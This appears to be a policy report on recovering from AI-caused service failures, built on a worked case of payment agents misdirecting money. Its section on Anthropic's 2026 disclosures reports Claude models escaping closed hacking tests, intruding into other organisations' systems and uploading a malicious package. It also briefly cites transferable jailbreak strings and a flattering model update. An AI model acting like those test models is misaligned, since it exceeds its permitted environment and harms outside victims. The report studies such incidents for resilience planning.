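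The argument is convincing for biological weapons but weaker for the worked case, in which a payment system is unavailable and its data are wrong. A cyber team would be competent to investigate that failure, but it would have no particular knowledge of rent arrears and might spend the first days looking for an intruder when there was none. California has already placed AI reports close to its cyber specialists. Developers find the portal for filing under SB 53 on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

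American proposals would give central roles to bodies with AI expertise. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommended a dedicated federal unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also wanted preset triggers for activating emergency plans and a clearer division of duties between agencies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, the lead agency for AI risks. It also calls for a standing process for post-incident reviews. The White House task force that told companies in October 2026 to remedy harm might now compete for the lead role.

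The Australian proposal would add AI to a system that already handles floods and fires, whereas the American ones would put AI specialists in the lead. The American approach is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous. None of the proposals makes anyone responsible for looking after people whose money has not arrived, because they were all written to deal with threats to national security or public safety.

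### Two ways of coordinating a recovery

The US National Disaster Recovery Framework, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published in 2011, provides for a federal recovery coordinator after a large disaster and encourages states to appoint their own. Six groups of agencies, each with a lead department, support the coordinator on subjects such as housing, the economy, and health and social services. The coordinator can bring departments together but cannot order them to spend money or change their rules, because the framework is guidance and creates no new legal powers.

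Hurricane Sandy, in October 2012, was an early test. Within six weeks President Obama had set up a separate rebuilding task force under the housing secretary, most likely because a coordinator without a budget had too little influence. The housing department went on to distribute a large share of the roughly $50 billion that Congress approved. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told FEMA to assess how effectively it was implementing the framework. In 2022 the GAO found that more than 30 federal entities still shared responsibility for disaster recovery. The coordinators may have helped, but they did not end the fragmentation.

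International aid agencies took another approach after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, when relief groups duplicated one another's work in some places and left gaps in others. From 2005 they organised themselves into "clusters", one for each type of aid. The World Health Organization leads on health, for example, and the World Food Programme on logistics. A lead agency is also the "provider of last resort", meaning it should fill a gap itself if nobody else does and it has the access and money.

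A 2010 evaluation of clusters in six countries by Julia Steets, François Grünewald and colleagues found that the clusters had improved coverage in some areas and reduced duplication, but often excluded national and local organisations. After the Haiti earthquake that year, many cluster meetings took place in English inside a UN base that Haitian groups found hard to enter.

For a payments failure, the duty of last resort is the part most worth copying. If a benefit agency must pay people itself when the payments firm cannot, it has a strong reason to keep its own list of recipients. The recovery lead needs a budget as well as a title, and should involve tenants' advisers and local charities from the start, since they will hear about evictions before any ministry.

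### A new AI body or the existing emergency agencies?

Under all-hazards planning, the same emergency agencies handle every disaster, whatever its cause. The best argument for this approach is that the cause may be unknown when people first need help. For the first few hours, a failed model looks like any other computer fault, and an AI agency would have to wait for a diagnosis before it knew that it was responsible for responding. A tenant whose wages have not arrived also needs much the same help whether the cause was an AI agent, a flood or a clerk's mistake.

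Existing agencies also have practice in handling emergencies. The California Legislature's *California Emergency Services Act* already covers "natural, manmade, or war-caused emergencies", and a background paper by the California State Senate (2023) describes a shared system for coordinating agencies and a warning centre staffed day and night. Those staff deal with fires every year. A new AI agency might go a decade without a disaster and lose its best people while it waits.

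Specialists also have a strong case for leading, because an AI failure may not be over when the recovery begins. An emergency office cannot judge whether other companies' agents have the same fault or when it is safe to switch the system back on. Emergency managers are also used to local disasters, where they can open a shelter, whereas the victims of a payments failure live all over the country and need a bank transfer.

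The law can be narrower than the phrase "all hazards" suggests. The US Stafford Act, which governs most federal disaster aid, defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion, so a payments failure would not qualify. The president could declare an "emergency" under the same act, but this generally provides less aid.

On balance, an existing emergency agency should lead the recovery, with AI specialists in charge of containment and advising on when to restore the system. Legislators would need to widen legal definitions of a disaster, such as the one in the Stafford Act, but that is easier than building a new agency. Governments should settle this division of roles in advance. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the US health department led the federal response until March 2020, when the White House handed operations to FEMA in the middle of the crisis.

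### A draft trigger for the worked case

This draft assumes most victims live in one US state. A national failure would need a federal official instead of the state one.

- The director of the state's emergency office may declare a provisional recovery when payments to at least 100,000 people are 24 hours late or have gone to the wrong accounts. A count from the payments firm, the banks or the benefit agencies is enough, and nobody has to show that AI was the cause.
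- The director must decide within 12 hours of receiving the count and publish the reasons. If the director is out of reach, the senior officer at the warning centre decides.
- A provisional declaration lasts 72 hours. During that time the recovery lead may demand payment records from companies, order agencies to use their fallbacks and spend up to a fixed sum on emergency payments.
- If the governor confirms the declaration, these powers last 30 days. Only the legislature may renew them, for 30 days at a time, and they end early once 99% of the missed payments have reached the right people.
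- The recovery lead must go on coordinating the agencies and publishing progress reports for two years, but without the power to give companies orders.

With 200,000 payments due each day, 100,000 people would have missed theirs after 12 hours. All 100,000 payments would be a day late by hour 36, so the director would have to decide by about hour 48 if the count arrived promptly. By then 400,000 people would have missed a payment, but the other 1.6 million would not yet be due one and might never miss it. A report filed at New York's 72-hour deadline would arrive after at least 600,000 people had gone unpaid. A report filed at California's 15-day deadline could arrive five days after the failure had ended.

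The standard of evidence is low because delay costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose a mistaken declaration wastes $500,000, and the $200 million in losses that a good plan could avert is spread evenly over the 10 days. Declaring a day earlier would then save $20 million in a real failure, so it is worthwhile if the chance of one is more than one in 40. The threshold should be somewhat higher in practice, since repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore the office and might frighten some into emptying their bank accounts.

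Confirmation by the governor has a precedent in California. A 2007 version of the state's code let the emergency director proclaim a state of emergency, but required the governor, once reachable, either to ratify it or to end it immediately. The 30-day limit follows Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Leaving renewal to the executive is risky. For example, American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

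This trigger would not detect a system that underpays people slightly for years, because no payment would be late. Slow failures need a separate trigger, such as a finding by a court, auditor or ombudsman that an automated system has repeated the same error in more than 10,000 cases. They also need a deadline for action, though not one measured in hours. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt it had raised by averaging a person's income was unlawful, but it did not announce general refunds until May 2020.

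## Keeping essential services running

A recovery lead can order an agency to use its fallback, but only if the agency has already prepared one. This takes months, so agencies have to do it before a failure. Banks, hospitals and utilities already make such preparations for fires, floods and power cuts, which they call business continuity planning. An international standard, ISO 22301, sets out what this planning should include. A service that relies on AI needs the same steps, with some changes.

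### The steps of continuity planning

An organisation begins by listing its critical services as the people who use them would describe them. "Paying this week's housing benefit" is a better entry than "running the payments platform" because it names the service rather than the system, so staff can ask how else they might provide it.

Planners then set the longest tolerable interruption for each service, which is how long it can be down before the harm becomes serious or permanent. In the worked case, they might allow one day for benefits to people without savings, three days for wages, two weeks for changes of bank details and several months for management statistics. These limits are judgements, and tenants' advisers are better placed than the IT department to make some of them.

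Next they map what each service depends on. This is difficult because suppliers may share a dependency that their customers can't see. A payments firm, for example, may buy fraud checks from one supplier and a telephone helpline from another without knowing that both run on the same model. The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. The map should include dependencies that could end for reasons other than a fault. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites UK banks' restricted access to Mythos, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, and advises banks to plan for a supplier that changes its terms or cuts them off.

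Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 226 sources relevant to the security of general-purpose AI in services such as energy, water, health care and finance. They found two obstacles to mapping which AI systems a service depends on. The tools for producing an AI bill of materials, a list of every component in an AI system, are still immature. Employees also use AI tools that nobody has approved or recorded, so a service may depend on a model that appears in no contract.

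Once they have the map, planners choose a fallback for each critical service and rehearse the switch to it. Rehearsing can be difficult. Thapa and colleagues point out that much AI security research assumes a controlled test environment, whereas infrastructure operators have to run continuously and get few chances to test. Switching only part of the service avoids most of this difficulty. If the payments firm sent one payment in a hundred through its fallback for a day each quarter, it would test the fallback on 2,000 payments each time and soon find problems such as expired passwords.

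### Comparing the fallbacks

Most fallbacks are of four types, which the table compares in rough terms.

| Fallback | Cost of keeping it ready | Time to switch | Weaknesses it may share with the failed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | High: trained staff and usable records | Hours to days | The same records and login system |
| A second model | Moderate: another contract and repeated testing | Minutes, if already tested | The same cloud provider, similar errors, exposure to the same attack |
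| An older version of the model | Low, while the developer still offers it | Minutes to hours | The same developer and servers, and possibly the same fault |
| Reduced service | Low to moderate: simple rules agreed in advance | Hours | The same records |

A second model can do the whole job at full speed and is good protection against one supplier's outage. It is weaker protection against bad decisions or an attack, because different models can share the same flaws. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that broke the safety training of models they could download, and some of the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots from other companies.

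Returning to an older version works well when an update caused the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that it had become too flattering, and began restoring the earlier version within days. But the developer decides how long an old version stays available, and the old version may no longer work with software that a deployer has rebuilt around the new one.

Reduced service means doing less and following simpler rules. Many American employers resorted to it in December 2021, when a ransomware attack shut down Kronos, a widely used timekeeping and payroll service, for several weeks. Some paid each worker the same amount as on an earlier pay cheque. People got most of their money on time, but nurses who had worked extra shifts over Christmas were underpaid, and employers spent months correcting the amounts. This is still probably the best fallback for a payments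 failure, because most tenants are better off with a roughly correct payment on Friday than an exact one two weeks later.

### Problems specific to AI

Manual work is the fallback that shares the fewest faults with a failed model, but the people who used to do it may no longer be able to. The best direct evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in the doctors' workload, may have caused the fall. Still, a fall that large within months suggests that planners should not count on skills lasting for years.

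Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator without automation. The pilots still flew well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and noticing that an instrument had failed. Benefit staff may similarly remember how to enter a payment long after they have lost the ability to spot a wrong one. Practice should therefore include cases with errors. Training 1,000 people for two days a year, at an assumed $300 a day each, would cost $600,000, more than half of the $1 million annual budget assumed earlier for the whole plan.

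Reliance on a few AI suppliers can also make services harder to keep running. The three largest suppliers provided 44% of the third-party AI models in use at UK financial firms by 2024, up from 18% in 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). Nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks now use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). If a supplier has an outage, many of its customers may switch to a rival at the same time, and the rival may not have the computing capacity to serve them all.

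It is uncertain how far a fault in one shared model would spread between sectors. Thapa and colleagues think one compromised model could plausibly affect many otherwise separate organisations, but only 23 of their 226 sources dealt with failures crossing between systems. They say the evidence is sparse because such failures are hard to observe. The evidence is better for ordinary software, where a single shared component can interrupt airlines and hospitals on the same morning.

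Finally, switching off a faulty AI system can itself interrupt the service. Suppose the agents in the worked case misdirect one payment in 20. On a day with 200,000 payments due, leaving them running sends 10,000 to the wrong accounts, while switching them off without a fallback stops all 200,000. Switching them off may still be right, since a misdirected payment is harder to fix than a late one, but whoever decides should know both numbers. The developer faces an even harder choice, because withdrawing the model from every customer may also cut off a hospital where it was working properly.

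Designers can make this choice less stark. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions, a person approves its riskier actions, and staff can reverse what it has done. A payments firm that gave its agents separate permissions for wages and benefits could stop one type of payment and keep the other running. Firms may resist such limits, mainly because they slow the agents down. Thapa and colleagues also found that operators have few incident playbooks written for AI, so in many organisations nobody has worked out which parts can be switched off separately.

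### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software and prevented them from restarting normally. Neither an attacker nor AI was involved. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

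CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because technicians often had to visit a machine, restart it in a special mode and delete a file by hand. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed. Delta Air Lines, which later sued CrowdStrike, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, but some of its rivals recovered much sooner.

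Parametrix, a firm that models the cost of technology outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. Many policies pay nothing for the first several hours of an interruption, and large companies had agreed to high deductibles. The estimate comes from a model, not audited accounts, and leaves out smaller companies and foreign ones.

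A hosted AI model would be easier to repair in one respect, because it runs on the supplier's servers and restoring an older version there restores it for every customer at once. But restoring the model would not undo what AI agents had already done, such as sending money to the wrong accounts. Recovery in the worked case would probably resemble recovery from the CrowdStrike update, which was withdrawn quickly but left millions of separate machines that took much longer to repair.

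### The Change Healthcare attack of February 2024

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024 it discovered a ransomware attack and disconnected its systems to stop it spreading. This was sensible, but it also stopped payments. Electronic prescribing returned in early March and the payments platform in mid-March, but the company did not list its claims clearing service as fully restored until November, about nine months after the attack.

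In the third week of the disruption, the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals. Financial harm was reported by 94%, and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. Moving to a rival was slow, and about two-thirds described it as difficult. Small practices had less to fall back on. In an American Medical Association survey that spring, 55% of respondents had used personal money to cover their practice's expenses. Those who suffered most may have been more likely to respond to these surveys, but the hospital figures are high enough to indicate widespread harm even allowing for considerable bias.

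Two lenders kept hospitals and clinics going. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, advanced about $3.3 billion and recovered the money automatically from later payments. It had recovered more than 96% by the time it stopped offering advances in July 2024. UnitedHealth lent about $9 billion without interest and had been repaid $3.2 billion by mid-October.

UnitedHealth's loans caused more argument. In March 2024 the hospital association objected that the original terms let the lender demand repayment within five days and change the agreement. UnitedHealth then relaxed the terms, promising not to ask for the money until business had returned to normal. In 2025 its subsidiary Optum began calling in loans and warned some practices that it might withhold payments on their insurance claims. Doctors replied that they had not recovered, and two Minnesota clinics went to court. The company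 whose systems had failed was by then judging whether the practices hurt by the failure were back to normal, a judgement that a recovery lead should give to someone else.

### Rules for critical suppliers

A bank can practise switching to its own backup, but it has little power to inspect the supplier of a model that thousands of other firms also use. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK have taken on some of that inspection.

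The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must report major computer failures, test whether they can withstand them, and keep a register of their technology contracts. The law also lets three EU supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by the EU securities regulator, ESMA, describes how the authorities did this. They collected the firms' registers, judged how important each supplier was and how easily customers could replace it, and gave the likely candidates a chance to object.

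In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group among them. A lead overseer can demand information from these companies, inspect them, recommend changes and in some circumstances fine them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list as of 3 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Officials at a conference in Paris the day before had said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they gave no timetable. One of them, Marc Andries, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise describes the extension as an eventual possibility.

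The British regime grew out of a worry about cloud computing. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024), and a 2023 law gave the Treasury power to designate "critical third parties". The regime took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury made its first designations only in July 2026. By then, a cloud outage in October 2025 had disrupted many financial firms, and a parliamentary committee had reported on AI in finance (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

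The first four companies the Treasury designated as critical third parties were European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). All nine must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators.

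No company whose main business is developing AI models is designated under either regime. Google is a partial exception, since it develops the Gemini models and both lists include its cloud business. But British oversight applies only to services that the Treasury considers systemic, so a company's presence on the list does not show that its models are covered. Form3 and Bottomline both supply payments technology, so a British version of the payments firm in the worked case might be supervised while the developer of its model was not.

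Designation may also lag behind changes in the market. The British process takes about six months from the Treasury's first letter to the supplier, with three months for the company to respond and up to three for a decision, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. European authorities rely on registers of contracts, where a developer may be hard to spot if banks buy its model through another software company.

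Adding the main AI developers to both lists would be worthwhile, mostly because a regulator could then ask them how they would withdraw a faulty model without cutting off customers who depend on it. This alone would not keep any service running. Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for their own continuity, and neither covers hospitals or benefit offices. Third parties caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*), so supplier oversight does not reach the source of most failures.

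### Paying 2 million people without the agents

In the worked case, suppose the benefit agencies and employers can assemble 1,000 staff who can each make 200 payments a day. At 200,000 payments a day, they would need 10 days to pay all 2 million people. If one person in five has no savings, the staff could pay those 400,000 people in two days.

The order of payment matters because the failure affects people on different days. Under the draft trigger, the staff would start about 48 hours into the failure, with 400,000 people already unpaid and another 200,000 falling due each day. They could pay people only as fast as new payments fell due, so the backlog would not shrink until the failure ended, and they would finish on day 12. If they paid people in the order the payments fell due, everyone would wait about two days. If they paid people without savings first, they would clear the 80,000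 of them already waiting in less than half a day, and 200 of the 1,000 staff could then handle new cases. Everyone else would wait about two and a half days.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each worker can process 200 payments a day, which allows 2.4 minutes per payment in an eight-hour shift. That is enough time to copy a checked amount from a list but not to investigate anything. At 10 minutes per payment, the same staff would need about 42 days to pay everyone and more than eight days to pay the people without savings.

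Keeping an up-to-date list of payments outside the payments firm's systems helps more than hiring another thousand people. If the agencies and employers keep their own copies of last month's payments, their banks can send most of the 2 million as an ordinary batch within a day or two. Staff then handle only the exceptions, such as new claimants and people who have changed banks. If one payment in ten is an exception, that leaves 200,000 cases, which staff can handle in a single day at the faster rate.

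Paying people quickly in an emergency can lead to more errors. In spring 2020 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions moved about 10,000 staff to deal with a surge in claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and relaxed some of its checks. People got their money, but estimated overpayments rose from 9.4% of spending on the benefit in 2019–20 to 14.5% in 2020–21. The relaxed checks explain only part of the increase, because the pandemic also changed who was claiming.

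Emergency payments in the worked case would be bridging payments, which recipients return once the original money arrives. (An interim payment to an injured person is different, because it counts towards compensation.) Bridging the whole $1.2 billion costs $60 million if the government recovers 95% of it. Medicare recovered slightly more than that from hospitals, but it could deduct the money from a steady flow of claims. Recovering $600 from someone who has changed jobs is harder, so the table also gives the cost at 85% recovery. The last column divides each cost by $4,000, the average knock-on loss, to show how many of the 100,000 knock-on losses the payments would have to prevent to cover their cost.

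| Who is paid | Paid out | Cost at 95% recovery | Cost at 85% recovery | Knock-on losses to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 million | $1.2 billion | $60 million | $180 million | 15,000–45,000 |
| 400,000 without savings | $240 million | $12 million | $36 million | 3,000–9,000 |

Paying only the people without savings is better value, since most evictions and repossessions would happen among them, but the payments firm does not know who they are, and finding out takes time. If 95% of the money is recovered, paying everyone costs $48 million more. If each day of delay costs $20 million, as in the calculation for the trigger, paying everyone is better whenever identifying the people without savings would take more than about two and a half days. This comparison slightly overstates the cost of paying everyone, because money the government fails to recover stays with the recipients and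 is not lost to society.

A sensible compromise is to immediately pay anyone on a benefit that already requires low savings, and to let others apply by declaring that they cannot cover the week's rent or food. The message that comes with the money should state the repayment terms, because the doctors in the Change Healthcare case were disputing theirs a year later. One workable rule is that nobody repays anything until the missing payment arrives, and that people who cannot return the $600 in one payment may pay $50 a month for a year.

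## Informing the public

The 2 million people need to know more than the repayment terms. Long before any emergency payment arrives, they will wonder whether their money is lost, whether to queue at the bank and what to tell their landlords. If officials don't answer these questions, people will ask relatives and strangers online, and some will hear from fraudsters before they hear from officials.

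### What a warning must contain

In a 1990 report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings. They concluded that a warning should cover five things: what the hazard is and what it can do, which places it threatens, how soon people must act, what they should do, and who is speaking. Many company notices omit most of this. A tenant who reads "We are aware of an issue with some payments" does not learn whether their wages will be late, or what to do about Friday's rent.

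Even a complete warning rarely makes people act at once. Mileti and Sorensen found that people first look for confirmation, such as by turning on the television or phoning a relative. This is a sensible precaution when acting is burdensome and the warning might be wrong, though officials may mistake it for apathy. In its manual on crisis communication, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises health officials to "be first, be right, be credible". It adds that people tend to believe the first account they hear, so a late official message has to displace a rumour.

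Planners should make official messages easy to confirm. If a tenant gets a text about missing wages and phones the bank, but the clerk has heard nothing about it, the text will look like a fraud. Banks, helplines and tenants' advisers therefore need to see the wording shortly before the public does.

In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. This is less reassuring than the earlier view of Mileti and Sorensen, who thought that a false alarm does little lasting damage if officials explain it. The finding is a reason for officials to state openly how certain a warning is, but not a good reason to delay the warning until they are certain.

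### The fear of panic

Researchers have looked for panic in disasters since the 1950s and have seldom found people fleeing or fighting one another without thinking, yet officials sometimes hold back bad news because they expect this behaviour. When hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center in 2001, about 99% of the people below the impact floors got out, and many survivors described strangers helping one another down the stairs. Panic occurs mainly when people in a confined space see a deadly threat and a closing exit, and few public warnings go to people in that position.

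Withholding information for fear of causing panic can be more dangerous than panic itself. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the Japanese government had computer forecasts of where radioactive material would drift, but did not publish them promptly. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, later said that officials had feared a panic. Disorganisation probably contributed to the delay too. Meanwhile, some residents of the town of Namie fled to a district in the path of the fallout and stayed there for days.

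A payments failure carries the risk of a bank run. If people fear for their savings, each has a good reason to withdraw them before others do, so a bank can run short of cash even if everyone behaves rationally. In September 2007, customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British bank, after the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The queues ended once the government had guaranteed the deposits. In the worked case, officials should check whether money already in people's accounts is safe and, if it is, say so early.

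### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but people nearby heard contradictory statements for five days.

On the first morning the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relied on the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, and told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. On the third day, officials at the headquarters of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mistook a radiation reading from directly above the plant for one at ground level nearby, and recommended an evacuation. The governor, Dick Thornburgh, first told people within 10 miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend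 NRC officials gave conflicting accounts of whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. It could not have exploded, because there was too little oxygen.

Thornburgh advised a few thousand people to leave, but about 144,000 left. Many probably left as a precaution because they couldn't tell which official was right.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that neither Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a specific plan for informing the public. Official sources were often confused or ignorant of the facts, and the news coverage reflected this, although journalists reported more reassuring statements than alarming ones. Metropolitan Edison lost its credibility within three days, partly because it was slow to confirm bad news. The commission concluded that the accident's main effect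 on health was mental stress.

The confusion eased after President Carter sent an NRC engineer, Harold Denton, to the site. From then on, Denton spoke about the reactor's condition and Thornburgh about whether people should leave.

### Hawaii's false missile alert, 2018

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency knew within minutes that the alert was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

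| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | An officer at the agency sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The governor, David Ige, learns that it is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but tells nobody who has already received it |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:24 | Ige does the same |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones |

The Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill with a recorded message that included the words "this is not a drill". The officer reported believing it, and the software then let the officer send a live alert without a colleague's approval.

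The delay had simpler causes. Nobody had written a message for a false alarm. Staff also thought they needed FEMA's permission to send a correction through the alert system, and spent time asking for it. Ige later admitted that he hadn't known the login for his Twitter account.

Alerts could then have only 90 characters. This one gave the hazard, the place and an instruction to take shelter, but not its source or how long people had. CDC researchers who studied Twitter posts from that morning found many people trying to check whether the threat was real, and others complaining that they did not know how to shelter. An agency that can issue a warning should have a correction ready, and whoever is on duty should be able to send it without asking permission.

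### Who responds after an AI incident

Unlike an emergency agency that has alarmed an entire state, a company whose AI system has harmed someone can often stay silent for a long time. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined who responds publicly to AI incidents, using 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged public responses to 48 of these incidents, and Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports about those 48. The editors had labelled 163 of the reports as responses, but only five met the database's own definition, which requires a direct public acknowledgement from a developer or deployer. In some of the others, a spokesperson had answered a journalist's question, often by blaming a supplier or the user. In many, the responses came from victims, parents or legislators.

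The few organisations that answered properly included Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay had posted racist messages, and the company behind a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. These organisations promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. Richards and colleagues found no response from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language models. They found only one response in the cases where a government body's use of AI had harmed the public, including cases of wrongful arrest.

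Responses were no more likely when it was clear who was responsible. A single organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of all the incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 with responses. That is about 16 incidents rather than the expected 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Regulation seemed to matter more, since companies that had harmed their users tended to give substantive responses when an existing law applied. Harmed organisations also seemed to get fuller responses than harmed individuals. Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, but it opened an official investigation within a month when it had harmed an organisation.

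Richards and colleagues call some of this evidence tentative. The database consists almost entirely of English-language news reports, and its editors began tagging responses only in 2023. Still, judging by the figures, the developer in the worked case might say nothing, because another company had deployed its model. The payments firm's contract should therefore require the developer to answer questions in public.

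### Anthropic's disclosures, July to September 2026

Some developers were more forthcoming in the summer of 2026. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Within a day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be closed and broken into other organisations' systems.

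According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company sent notice on 27 July to the three organisations and the firm that had built the tests, but it had not yet reached one of the three. It told the public on 30 July. Telling the organisations first was sensible, because they had passwords to change and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

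Anthropic urged other AI developers to search their own records, but gave the general public no advice. Most people did not need to do anything, except possibly the owners of 15 systems that had run a malicious software package one of the models had uploaded to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Anthropic gave technical details to PyPI's staff but did not name the package in its July post, so readers could not use the post to check their systems. To protect the victims, it also withheld their names and most of the test records.

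Anthropic later revised its explanation of the cause. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models appeared to believe that they were in a simulation. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company added two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis.

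Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search of about 141,000 test records had missed. A second search covered about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that in the January incident the model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic did not find this until August, so the company could not have told the victim for at least six months.

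A week before the September disclosure, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that it would not release its logs or say whether the three incidents were the only ones. Casar had also asked whether the company had told any government body about other cases of models acting outside their permitted environments, and found that its reply did not address the question.

Anthropic was right to disclose the intrusions within a week, but it should not have included a theory of the cause, which the victims did not need to protect themselves. It could have announced three intrusions "so far" and left the explanation of the models' behavior for later.

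### The cryptography warning of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries had caused no known harm, but deciding what to tell the public was harder because a detailed warning would help attackers as well as defenders.

AI companies told the US government first about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced the disclosure and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. Some companies already knew more. *NSA Post-Quantum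 Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said that the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal".

Specific advice went mainly to network operators. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods it had not approved, and suggested larger versions of older methods as a stopgap. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) told the public in a joint statement with OpenAI that there was no immediate threat and that "everyone else" could help by following the NSA's steps. Those steps were written for military contractors, and a household would have struggled to follow them.

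The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and nobody officially named the algorithms. Outsiders spent the intervening days guessing, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected some of what they said. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that two of the main types of encryption on the web were affected, two security specialists pointed to one family of algorithms, and a former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the advisories. A short statement from the US standards agency, NIST, seemed to concern different research, which Anthropic had already published. Soghoian worried that organisations would rush their upgrades and knock out important systems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that other experts also wanted businesses to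 move quickly but saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Officials were clearly right to withhold the methods. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is less clear. Defenders need the names to decide what to replace first, but attackers would also have learned from them where to look.

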